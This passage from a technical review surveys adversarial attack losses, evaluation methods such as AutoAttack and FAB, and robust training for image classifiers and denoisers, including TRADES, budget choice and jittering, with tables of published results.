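An attacker who knows the norm and the budget must still choose a loss to maximise. Gradient attacks maximise a smooth substitute for the classification error, usually cross-entropy. The error itself is 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. Most tiny changes to an image don't change the predicted category, so the gradient of the error is zero almost everywhere, and at the decision boundary the error jumps and has no gradient.

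A loss that works as a substitute for classification error in training can fail in an attack. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error (up to a constant factor). Training lowers this bound, which limits the error, but an attack can raise the bound without raising the error.

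In their example with ten categories, the attacker can reach two outputs. The first gives the correct category a probability of 11%, one other category 9% and the remaining eight 10% each. The second gives the correct category 49% and a wrong one 51%. Cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first output and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it picks the first, which is still classified correctly. This cannot happen with two categories, because cross-entropy then rises exactly when the correct category's lead shrinks.

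### Cross-entropy, margin and ratio losses

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each category and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an image with correct label $c$, the three main attack losses are

$$\mathrm{CE}=-\log p_c=-z_c+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

$$\mathrm{Margin}=\max_{i\ne c}z_i-z_c,$$

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\ne c}z_i-z_c}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

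where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits.

The margin loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Robey and colleagues prove that if its maximum over the perturbation set is not positive, no allowed perturbation causes an error. Maximising this loss is therefore equivalent to looking for a misclassification, although a gradient search may miss the maximum.

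Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the third loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes neither the predicted class nor the ratio. The loss needs at least three classes.

Take three logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first category correct, and multiply them by 100.

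| | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct category | 0.867 | 1 after rounding |
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | 0 after rounding |
| Cross-entropy gradient, per logit | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 | 0, 0, 0 after rounding |
| Margin loss | −2 | −200 |
| DLR loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The two classifiers give the same answer for every image, so they are equally robust. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

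$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=(p_c-1)\nabla_x z_c+\sum_{i\ne c}p_i\nabla_x z_i.$$

After the rescaling, each coefficient is at most about $10^{-87}$, and the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use cannot represent anything below about $10^{-45}$. The computed gradient is therefore exactly zero, and PGD started from such a point does not move. The margin's gradient becomes 100 times larger, which does not affect an attack that uses only its sign or direction. Only an extreme rescaling could cause numerical problems for the margin.

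Defensive distillation, a well-known defence, divides the logits by a temperature $T$ during training but not during testing, so the network learns logits about $T$ times larger. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T=100$. In the defence's original tests on MNIST, an earlier attack's success rate fell from 91% at $T=1$ to 0.5% at $T=100$. Later attacks using the margin loss succeeded every time, and the average perturbation they needed did not depend on the temperature.

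Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, using the same search method each time. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. The gaps were much larger on some networks. On one, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with the margin loss than with DLR, while DLR never left accuracy more than five points higher than the margin loss did. On networks trained for l2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

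Cross-entropy did best against classifiers with random components. Such a classifier may give different answers to the same image, so barely crossing the decision boundary isn't enough. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct category after the first error.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune beyond the norm and budget:

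- APGD-CE maximises cross-entropy using a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
- APGD-T uses the same search with a targeted DLR loss, which raises the logit of one chosen wrong category above the correct one. It tries the nine wrong categories with the highest logits on the original image.
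- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also trying nine wrong categories.
- Square Attack lowers the correct category's lead by random search and uses no gradients.

The last of these, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), starts in l-infinity by adding vertical stripes of $\pm\varepsilon$ to the image. It then sets the perturbation in a randomly placed square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ in each colour channel, keeps the change if it shrinks the correct class's lead, and gradually reduces the size of the squares. It needs only the classifier's scores, so vanishing gradients do not affect it.

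AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein's results show why one attack is not enough. The table gives percent accuracy for three CIFAR-10 networks, followed by Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. The first was trained with a replacement for softmax cross-entropy, and the second with a method that controls the network's level sets. The third has activations that make its output discontinuous.

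| Network | Unperturbed | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement loss | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Level-set control | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Discontinuous activations | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

A tester using only cross-entropy would have reported 89.5% robust accuracy for a network with no robustness. FAB found no errors on the third network, where Square Attack was the strongest. The attacks also fail on different images, so accuracy under all of them combined can be lower than under the best single attack. Across 49 networks without random components, APGD-T was the most dependable attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up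 to 70 and FAB up to 59.

Robey and colleagues built a simpler attack, BETA, which maximises the margin separately for every wrong category and keeps the best result. On nine strong CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack. APGD-T with 30 steps did equally well or slightly better on all nine. Both attacks target each wrong category with a logit-based loss, and this seems to be why they improve on cross-entropy. Trying every category takes little compute when there are ten, but a lot when there are 1,000, as in ImageNet.

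### Attacks that need no budget

FAB is a minimum-norm attack. Instead of maximising a loss inside a ball, it minimises $\|\delta\|_p$ subject to the classifier being wrong. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, treat the logits as linear around the current point. The distance to the boundary with another category $i$ is then

$$\frac{|z_i-z_c|}{\|\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_c\|_q},$$

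where $q$ gives the dual norm, as in the linear classifier's distance formula. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Find the category whose approximate boundary is nearest to the current point.
2. Find the points on that boundary closest to the current point and to the original image. Move to a weighted average of the two, with a slight overshoot.
3. If the classifier is now wrong, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. Then move 10% of the way back towards the original image.
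4. Repeat for a set number of steps, then refine the best result by searching along the line between it and the original image.

Rescaling the logits multiplies the top and bottom of the distance formula by the same number, so it has no effect on FAB.

One run of FAB gives the size $r$ of the smallest successful perturbation it found for each image. The share of images with $r>\varepsilon$ estimates robust accuracy at every budget $\varepsilon$ without repeating the attack. As with any attack, this estimate is an upper bound. FAB works poorly on randomized classifiers because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can make the classification correct again.

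Carlini and Wagner's attack is of the same type, but it minimises a weighted sum of perturbation size and loss, as Szegedy and colleagues did. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared seven choices for the loss. On MNIST with randomly chosen target categories, the attack always succeeded with cross-entropy, and the perturbations had an average l2 length of 4.35. It also always succeeded with the margin between logits, and the average length was only 3.47. With the same margin computed from probabilities, it succeeded only 44% of the time.

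The shape of softmax explains this. Between an image and its adversarial version, the target class's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A weight large enough to start the search is far too large once the probability begins to climb, so the attack overshoots. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found a similar effect on a small CIFAR-10 network, where replacing logits with probabilities or cross-entropy lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 88.6%.

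### Adversarial training and TRADES

Cross-entropy is easier to justify as a training loss, where the aim is to push an upper bound down. Plain adversarial training minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed images alone. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts: the ordinary error, and the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within the budget of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

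$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),c)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/p'_i)$, measures how far the probabilities for the perturbed image have moved from those for the clean one. The divergence does not involve the label, so a trainer can also compute it on unlabelled images. At $\delta=0$ it is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image.

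The weight $\beta$ sets the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and stability. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

| Weight $\beta$ | Unperturbed | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced ordinary accuracy by four. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only six points and reduced ordinary accuracy by five. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as $1/\lambda$, but some later papers use $\lambda$ for the weight itself, so "$\lambda=6$" can mean a weight of 6 or of one sixth.

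The TRADES paper illustrates the trade-off with points on a line whose label alternates between strips of width $\varepsilon$. The most accurate classifier makes no ordinary errors but can be fooled at every point, while a constant classifier is wrong half the time with or without an attack. As $\beta$ grows, TRADES tends towards the constant classifier. However, every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a point whose true label differs, so the budget breaks the rule that perturbations must preserve the label. The example therefore does not show that robustness reduces accuracy when the budget follows that rule.

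The main comparison in the TRADES paper used a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, at the same budget. TRADES with a weight of 6 reached 84.9% ordinary accuracy and 56.6% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' plain adversarial training. With a weight of 1, it reached 88.6% and 49.1%, better than plain adversarial training on both measures.

The gain persisted under AutoAttack, where Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy of 53.1% for TRADES and 44.0% for plain adversarial training. But they also measured 53.4% for a network that Rice and colleagues trained with plain adversarial training and early stopping. That network was twice as wide, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the original advantage may have come from training the baseline for too long.

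### Training losses compared at the same budget

Robey and colleagues used several methods to train ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. MART is similar to TRADES but gives more weight to images the network classifies poorly. BETA training creates adversarial examples by maximising the margin, then minimises cross-entropy on them. The table gives accuracy for the version of each network chosen by early stopping, and also the final version's accuracy under APGD.

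| Training | Unperturbed | APGD, early stopping | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10-step PGD | 83.7% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| TRADES, weight 5 | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| MART, weight 5 | 78.8% | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With early stopping, the four methods are within two points of each other under attack. BETA's clearest advantage is that it did not lose robustness late in training. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that maximising the wrong loss causes the usual decline, but they tested only one kind of network on one dataset. BETA also needs a separate attack for each wrong category.

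*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared TRADES with plain adversarial training for fine-tuning pretrained networks. TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with network size. Convolutional and hybrid networks benefited most, while attention-based networks did about equally well with either loss.

Methods compared at the same budget can differ in more than the training loss. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), all methods train at 8/255 in l-infinity or 128/255 in l2, but TRADES creates its examples by maximising the divergence, while the others use a standard ten-step PGD attack. The paper sets the TRADES weight to 6, whereas *Generalist++* sets it to 1. Robust accuracy differed by more than seven points between these two weights in the original TRADES experiments, so a TRADES result is hard to interpret without the weight.

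*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) creates training examples by maximising the sum of cross-entropy and the divergence. The divergence is meant to avoid perturbations that leave the ranking of the categories unchanged, but it does not guarantee this, since probabilities can change a lot while staying in the same order. The margin loss addresses the problem more directly.

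Researchers also disagree on the theoretical question of whether minimising such losses leads to the lowest possible robust error, a property called calibration. Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES from calibrated losses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that approximating the divergence term loses this property in practice.

### Training losses at large budgets

With a large budget, cross-entropy training can produce a classifier that ignores the image. A classifier that assigns equal probability to ten categories has a cross-entropy of $\log 10\approx2.30$ on every image, and no perturbation can raise it. If the attacker can raise the loss of every more informative classifier above that value, this constant classifier minimizes the training loss.

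*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that this happens for linear models once the budget is large enough. With two equally common classes labelled $\pm1$, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the worst-case loss of a linear classifier is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-c(w^\top x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_q}\right).$$

Differentiating its average at $w=0$ and $b=0$ shows that the constant classifier is optimal when

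$$\varepsilon\ge\tfrac12\|m_+-m_-\|_p,$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average images of the two classes. In l-infinity, the threshold is half the largest difference between the two averages at any pixel value. Deep networks can use more than the class averages, so they may tolerate larger budgets, but they can run into a similar problem early in training. The same paper found that large budgets kept networks from leaving poor starting regions, and it recommends increasing the budget gradually.

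TRADES is less prone to this failure because its first term still rewards correct answers on clean images. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reported that plain adversarial training had very unstable gradients at 64/255 and did not converge, while TRADES reached about 50% accuracy on the training data. However, Addepalli and colleagues' results at 16/255 showed that TRADES is not necessarily the better choice at large budgets.

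At moderately large budgets, the choice between the two losses may matter little. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each. At an l2 budget of 1.0, both models reached zero training loss but generalised poorly, with robust accuracy on test images only just above 50%. At a budget of 2.0, robust accuracy was below 50% for both.

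### How a weak loss makes a budget look safe

A weak attack loss raises measured accuracy at every budget, so a model appears to withstand larger perturbations than it does. It can also mislead someone choosing a training budget. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets from 1/255 to 12/255 and tested them all at 8/255. The network trained at 4/255 was the most accurate under PGD, which suggested that training at half the test budget was enough.

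Croce and Hein later tested two published networks from this work, with reported accuracies of 58.6% and 66.9%. Their accuracies were 59.1% and 69.6% under APGD with cross-entropy, 33.6% and 29.7% under the same search with the targeted DLR loss, and 29.4% and 26.9% under the full AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained at the full 8/255, had 44.0% accuracy. The training methods also differed, so this does not prove that 4/255 was the wrong budget, but the original evidence for it was unreliable.

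A weak attack during training can also leave a network with no resistance to PGD, as Mądry and colleagues found with FGSM. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, studied how this happens at a fixed budget. Resistance to PGD can collapse suddenly while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above accuracy on clean images. One network trained at 8/255 did well against FGSM steps of 6/255 but badly against steps of 2/255. It had learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes instead of the whole perturbation set. Varying the step size during training prevented the collapse.

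## Choosing the norm and budget for denoisers

A denoiser should output the same clean image however its input is perturbed, so the rule that a classifier's budget must be small enough to preserve the label does not limit a denoiser's budget. Researchers instead compare the norm of the perturbation with the norm of the noise that the denoiser is supposed to remove, or of the image itself. Both comparisons are simplest in the l2 norm.

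### Why the l2 norm suits denoising

The usual measure of noise $z$ is its energy (sum of squares) per pixel value, $\|z\|_2^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, this is very close to $\sigma^2$. In a 256 by 256 grayscale image, it typically varies by only about 0.6% between samples. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 15/255$ therefore has an l2 norm of about $15/255\cdot\sqrt n$. An l2 budget of $5/255\cdot\sqrt n$, which is an RMS change of 5/255, gives the attacker about as much energy as Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 5/255$.

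Denoisers are usually trained to minimize squared error, and PSNR depends only on the mean squared error. A tester can therefore compare the size of a perturbation directly with the error it causes.

The l-infinity norm fits noise less well. In Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5/255, about 11% of the values exceed 8/255 in magnitude, so an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains practically no sample of that noise. Robustness to every perturbation in the ball therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to this noise, even though the noise has less energy than the budget allows.

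The drawback of l2 is again that an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. On a 256 by 256 grayscale image, an RMS budget of 5/255 is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white.

### A zero-mean attack

Yan and colleagues designed an attack specifically for denoisers. It starts from a noisy image $y$ with ground truth $x$ and looks for

$$\max_\delta \|f(y+\delta)-x\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_2\le\rho,\quad \frac1n\sum_i\delta_i=0.$$

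The second constraint excludes a uniform change in brightness, which can lower the PSNR without adding visible noise. If every pixel value in an output with a PSNR of 32.78 dB rises by 5/255, the PSNR falls to about 30.4 dB.

The constraint removes only this pattern. A perturbation can still brighten the left half of a picture and darken the right half by the same amount, or raise the red values in a colour image and lower the blue ones.

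The attack is PGD with an l2 budget and one extra projection. After each gradient step, it subtracts the mean of $\delta$ from every value, so that the new mean is zero, then shrinks $\delta$ to length $\rho$ if it is longer. Yan and colleagues prove that these two projections in sequence give the nearest point that lies in both sets, which does not hold for sets in general. Shrinking a zero-mean perturbation leaves its mean at zero, so the second projection does not undo the first. The attack then clips the perturbed image to the allowed pixel range, which can move the mean slightly away from zero.

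The attacked image contains Gaussian noise $z$ plus the perturbation $\delta$, and the length of $z+\delta$ is at most the sum of their lengths. Yan and colleagues therefore reduce the Gaussian part by the RMS budget to keep the total within a chosen level. For example, Gaussian noise of 10/255 plus a perturbation of 5/255 stays within 15/255. The total reaches 15/255 only if the perturbation points in the same direction as the noise. If the two are perpendicular, their squared lengths add, and the total is $\sqrt{10^2+5^2}/255$, or about 11.2/255. Because the total never exceeds 15/255, a higher noise level cannot explain why a denoiser does worse on the attacked image than on one with Gaussian noise of 15/255.

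The DnCNN networks tested had been trained on Gaussian noise of every level from 0 to 25/255, so a total of 15/255 was well within the training range. The table gives average PSNR in decibels on 68 grayscale photographs. The attack columns show the RMS budget.

| Total noise | Training | Gaussian only | Attack, 3/255 | Attack, 5/255 | Attack, 7/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15/255 | ordinary | 31.68 | 27.98 | 26.66 | 26.08 |
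| 15/255 | perturbed images only | 31.53 | 28.74 | 27.43 | 26.68 |
| 15/255 | hybrid | 31.36 | 29.52 | 28.34 | 27.34 |
| 25/255 | ordinary | 29.16 | 26.20 | 24.26 | 23.12 |
| 25/255 | perturbed images only | 29.05 | 27.02 | 25.51 | 24.34 |
| 25/255 | hybrid | 28.88 | 27.48 | 26.40 | 25.32 |

With ordinary training, an attack of 5/255 lowered the PSNR by about 5 dB at both noise levels. At the 15/255 noise level, uniform random noise with the same energy as the Gaussian noise did not lower it at all. The harm therefore comes from the perturbation's spatial pattern, not from its energy or an unfamiliar distribution of values. At the same noise level, the attack lowered the PSNR of a network for colour images from 33.98 to 29.31 dB. The attack took only five gradient steps, so more steps might have lowered the PSNR further.

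### Hybrid adversarial training

The hybrid method in the table minimises

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta}\|f(y)-x\|_2^2+\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\|f(y)-f(y+\delta)\|_2^2,$$

where $\delta$ comes from the zero-mean attack. The first term rewards accurate denoising of ordinary noise, and the second keeps the outputs for the clean and attacked inputs close together. If both distances are small, the output for the attacked input must also be close to the ground truth. TRADES has the same structure for classifiers. With $\beta=0$ the method reduces to ordinary training, and a very large $\beta$ favours a network that returns the same picture for every input.

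Yan and colleagues set $\beta=1$ for these tests and trained with a one-step attack of 5/255. At total noise of 15/255, hybrid training raised PSNR by 1.7 dB under the 5/255 attack and lowered it by 0.3 dB on Gaussian noise. Training on perturbed images alone raised PSNR by 0.8 dB under attack and lowered it by 0.15 dB on Gaussian noise. The hybrid network also did better under a 7/255 attack, which exceeds its training budget. The protection is only partial, because the 5/255 attack still lowered the hybrid network's PSNR by 3 dB.

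Results on photographs with real camera noise give a stronger reason to train this way. All the DnCNN networks below, except the one in the last row, were trained only on clean pictures with artificial Gaussian noise added. The table also includes BM3D, a classical method that combines similar patches of the image, for comparison. The scores are again average PSNR in decibels, on three sets of photographs from digital cameras and smartphones.

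| Method | PolyU | CC | SIDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 37.40 | 35.19 | 25.65 |
| DnCNN, ordinary training | 35.86 | 33.56 | 27.20 |
| DnCNN, perturbed images only | 36.77 | 34.49 | 27.08 |
| DnCNN, hybrid training | 37.82 | 36.26 | 33.44 |
| DnCNN, real noisy and clean pairs | – | – | 33.50 |

On SIDD, hybrid training reduced the squared error to about a quarter of that from ordinary training and performed almost as well as the network trained on real noise. Training only on perturbed images gave no improvement there, so the form of the training loss mattered as well as the budget.

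Yan and colleagues chose their training budget by testing performance on real-world denoising. They tried RMS budgets from 0 to 11/255 and settled on 5/255, after finding that results on PolyU and CC began to fall above 7/255. They suggest that large perturbations may gather on edges and textures, unlike natural noise. Choosing a budget by performance on the kind of noise the denoiser will have to remove is better than following convention. But they compared budgets on two of the datasets in the table, so the PolyU and CC scores may be slightly too favourable. Choosing the budget on separate photographs would avoid this bias.

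### The best linear denoiser

Krainovic and colleagues derived the best denoiser under an l2 attack in a simplified setting. Each image is a random Gaussian combination of $k$ fixed patterns, so the images lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional pixel space. The images have average energy $S$. Gaussian noise spreads over all $n$ dimensions, and the part inside the subspace has average energy $N$. The denoiser must be linear, $f(y)=Hy$, with a symmetric matrix $H$.

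They prove that as $k$ grows, the best such denoiser projects the input onto the subspace and multiplies the result by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The projection removes all the noise outside the subspace without changing the image. Multiplying by $\alpha$ weakens the remaining noise but also the image.

Without an attack, the output misses the image by an error vector with average energy $(1-\alpha)^2S+\alpha^2N$. The first part is lost image and the second is leftover noise. The worst perturbation points in the same direction as this error and lengthens it by $\alpha\varepsilon$, which gives a robust risk of

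$$R_\varepsilon=\left(\alpha\varepsilon+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2S+\alpha^2N}\right)^2.$$

Minimising this over $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{S+N}\left(S-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{SN}}{\sqrt{S+N-\varepsilon^2}}\right)\quad\text{if }\varepsilon^2<S,$$

and $\alpha=0$ otherwise. The ordinary error of the best robust denoiser is $SN/(S+N-\varepsilon^2)$, which rises with the budget. In this setting, robustness always costs some accuracy.

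Take a signal energy of $S=1$, in-subspace noise energy of $N=0.16$ and a budget of $\varepsilon=0.3$.

| | Best without an attack | Best against $\varepsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage factor $\alpha$ | 0.862 | 0.762 |
| Ordinary error | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| Robust risk at $\varepsilon=0.3$ | 0.397 | 0.379 |

Designing the denoiser for the attack lowers the robust risk by about 5% and raises the ordinary error by about 8%. The resulting denoiser has the lowest robust risk of any linear denoiser of this kind, yet the attack still raises its error about 2.5-fold, from 0.150 to 0.379. A large rise in error under attack therefore doesn't by itself show that a denoiser is badly designed, and a tester should compare it with the rise for a good simple denoiser.

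### The signal energy as an upper limit

The theorem also gives an upper limit on the budget. If $\varepsilon^2\ge S$, the attacker can subtract a typical image completely by choosing $\delta=-x$, which leaves the denoiser only noise. The best output is then blank, as the formula for $R_\varepsilon$ shows. Starting from $\alpha=0$, a small increase in $\alpha$ shortens the error by $\sqrt S$ per unit of $\alpha$ but lets the attacker lengthen it by $\varepsilon$ per unit, so a nonzero output helps only if $\varepsilon<\sqrt S$.

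Krainovic and colleagues saw the same change in U-nets, convolutional networks common in image restoration. They trained these networks adversarially with squared budgets of up to 1.5 times the average signal energy. Once the squared budget roughly equaled the average signal energy, the trained denoisers returned zero for every input, as the theorem predicts for linear denoisers.

This limit is far too high to serve as a budget. For images with an RMS pixel value of 0.5, it allows an RMS change of 0.5, or about 128/255. The main denoising experiments used squared budgets from 0 to 0.3 times the signal energy. For the same images, the largest of these allows an RMS change of about 70/255, which can lower the PSNR between the perturbed and original inputs to 11 dB. Yan and colleagues' budget of 5/255 corresponds to a squared budget of about 0.0015 times the signal energy.

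A ratio of 0.3 can therefore look small but allow a very large change. The same ratio also gives a brighter image a larger budget, even if its noise is the same, because a brighter image has more signal energy. The noise level is usually a better reference, and a paper that reports a ratio to signal energy should also give the RMS change.

### Jittering

Adversarial training is slow because it runs an attack at every update. Jittering instead adds extra Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ to each input and keeps the same ground truth as the target.

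In the simplified setting, the best denoiser for jittered inputs is again a projection followed by shrinkage, this time with a factor of $S/(S+N+k\sigma_w^2)$. Setting this equal to the robust $\alpha$ gives the amount of jitter that produces exactly the same denoiser:

$$k\sigma_w^2=\frac{\varepsilon^2N+\varepsilon\sqrt{SN(S+N-\varepsilon^2)}}{S-\varepsilon^2}.$$

With the numbers above, the jitter needs an energy of 0.152 inside the subspace, which is almost as much as the original noise of 0.16 and 1.7 times the attacker's energy of $\varepsilon^2=0.09$. The jitter needs more energy than the attack because it is random and, unlike the attack, mostly not aligned with the error.

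Krainovic and colleagues tested this on U-nets that denoised colour photographs. They trained on about 34,000 ImageNet crops of 128 by 128 pixels and measured robust risk on 2,000 full-sized pictures. They chose the jitter level for each budget by searching on separate validation images.

For budgets up to 0.3 of the signal energy, jittering gave about the same robust risk as adversarial training, and its ordinary error was lower, especially at large budgets. Training with jittering took 3.0 GPU hours, the same as ordinary training, compared with 9.7 hours for adversarial training with three attack steps. However, jittering produced smoother pictures at large budgets, so a tester should look at the outputs as well as the scores.

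The best jitter levels followed the formula closely when Krainovic and colleagues set the subspace dimension to 32,000 out of 49,152. Real photographs do not lie in a subspace, so this dimension works more like a fitted constant, which makes the agreement weaker support for the theory. Anyone training on a new dataset would still need to search for the best jitter level.

Not all of the other equivalences from the linear setting carry over to networks. For a linear denoiser, jittering has the same effect as penalising large weights. But in U-nets that denoised grayscale images, the weight penalty gave less robust and less accurate results than jittering. Penalising the network's derivatives with respect to its input worked about as well as jittering and smoothed the images less, but each training epoch took four times as long.

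Training on strong noise does not always protect a denoiser. Yan and colleagues' ordinary networks were trained on Gaussian noise of up to 25/255 but still failed at a total noise level of 15/255. One likely reason is that they learned to estimate the noise level and adjust to it, so training on strong noise did not make them more robust when the noise was weak. Krainovic and colleagues instead trained each network for a single, unusually high noise level of 64/255, with the jitter added on top.

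The theorem assumes Gaussian images in a subspace, Gaussian noise, a symmetric linear denoiser and an l2 attack on squared error. It is exact only in the limit of large $k$, though the same denoiser is nearly optimal for finite $k$. It gives no guarantee for a neural network or an l-infinity budget. Jittering matches robust training exactly only for denoising, and it can do slightly worse when the measurement blurs the image or omits part of it.

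### Where researchers still use l-infinity

Many tests of denoisers use l-infinity because they adapt attacks designed for classifiers. *Deep Image Destruction* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies a budget of 8/255 to 16 networks for five tasks, including three DnCNN denoisers. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) tests restoration models in both l2 and l-infinity. A shared budget makes tasks easy to compare, but it is unrelated to the noise level.

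Choi and colleagues concluded that attacks on the denoisers largely failed, which seems to contradict Yan and colleagues. Much of the difference may come from Choi and colleagues' score, which divides the PSNR between the original and perturbed inputs by the PSNR between the two outputs. A score of 1 means that the output changed as much as the input. The denoisers scored close to 1, well below most of the other networks.

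A gain of 1 is still poor for a denoiser, because the whole perturbation has passed through. In Yan and colleagues' grayscale tests at total noise of 25/255, an attack of 5/255 raised the RMS error of the output from about 8.9/255 to 15.6/255, which implies a gain of at least roughly 1.3. With an input PSNR of 30 dB, the same gain would score only 1.08 on Choi and colleagues' scale. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, although one paper describes denoisers as resistant and the other as vulnerable. Denoisers with bounded gain avoid this amplification by design. In Shukla and Nair's measurements, the output of theirs changed much more slowly with the perturbation's l2 norm than that of DnCNN or Restormer.

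In *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023) used an l-infinity budget of 0.012, about 3/255, on grayscale images with Gaussian noise of 25/255. Five steps of PGD lowered the average PSNR of a DnCNN built for that noise level from 29.8 to 29.0 dB. For a blind DnCNN, which handles a range of unknown noise levels, the average PSNR fell from 29.8 to 25.8 dB.

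Yan and colleagues ran a similar test on the same 12 pictures, also with a blind DnCNN. Their l2 attack, with an RMS budget of 3/255, lowered the PSNR by 3.9 dB, from 30.39 to 26.51 dB, compared with a drop of 4.0 dB for Ning and colleagues' l-infinity attack. The networks were not identical, and Ning and colleagues added the perturbation to the full noise instead of reducing the Gaussian part first. Even so, the choice between the two norms seems to matter little for a blind DnCNN when the RMS changes match. The stronger argument for l2 is that its budget is easier to interpret and justify.

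Ning and colleagues also tried an l2 version of their attack because the l-infinity version slightly changed the distribution of the noise. The l2 version kept the noise closer to Gaussian. On one example image, it lowered PSNR by about 0.81 dB, compared with about 1.06 dB for the l-infinity version.

The starting image mattered more. Perturbing a noise-free image by up to 0.157 (40/255), about as strong as the usual noise, barely lowered the PSNR of the output. A test that perturbs only noise-free images can therefore make a denoiser look robust, so the attack should start from a noisy image.

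Their adversarial training results call for more caution. They trained on equal numbers of Gaussian and attacked images and reported that the drop under attack shrank from 0.8 to 0.1 dB, with no loss on ordinary noise. But in their table, the attacked images have a higher average PSNR after denoising than the unattacked ones, 29.7 against 29.6 dB. An attack that maximises the retrained network's error should not raise its PSNR. The test perturbations may have been computed against the original networks, in which case the result shows resistance only to attacks on those networks.

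### Perturbations that do not look like ordinary noise

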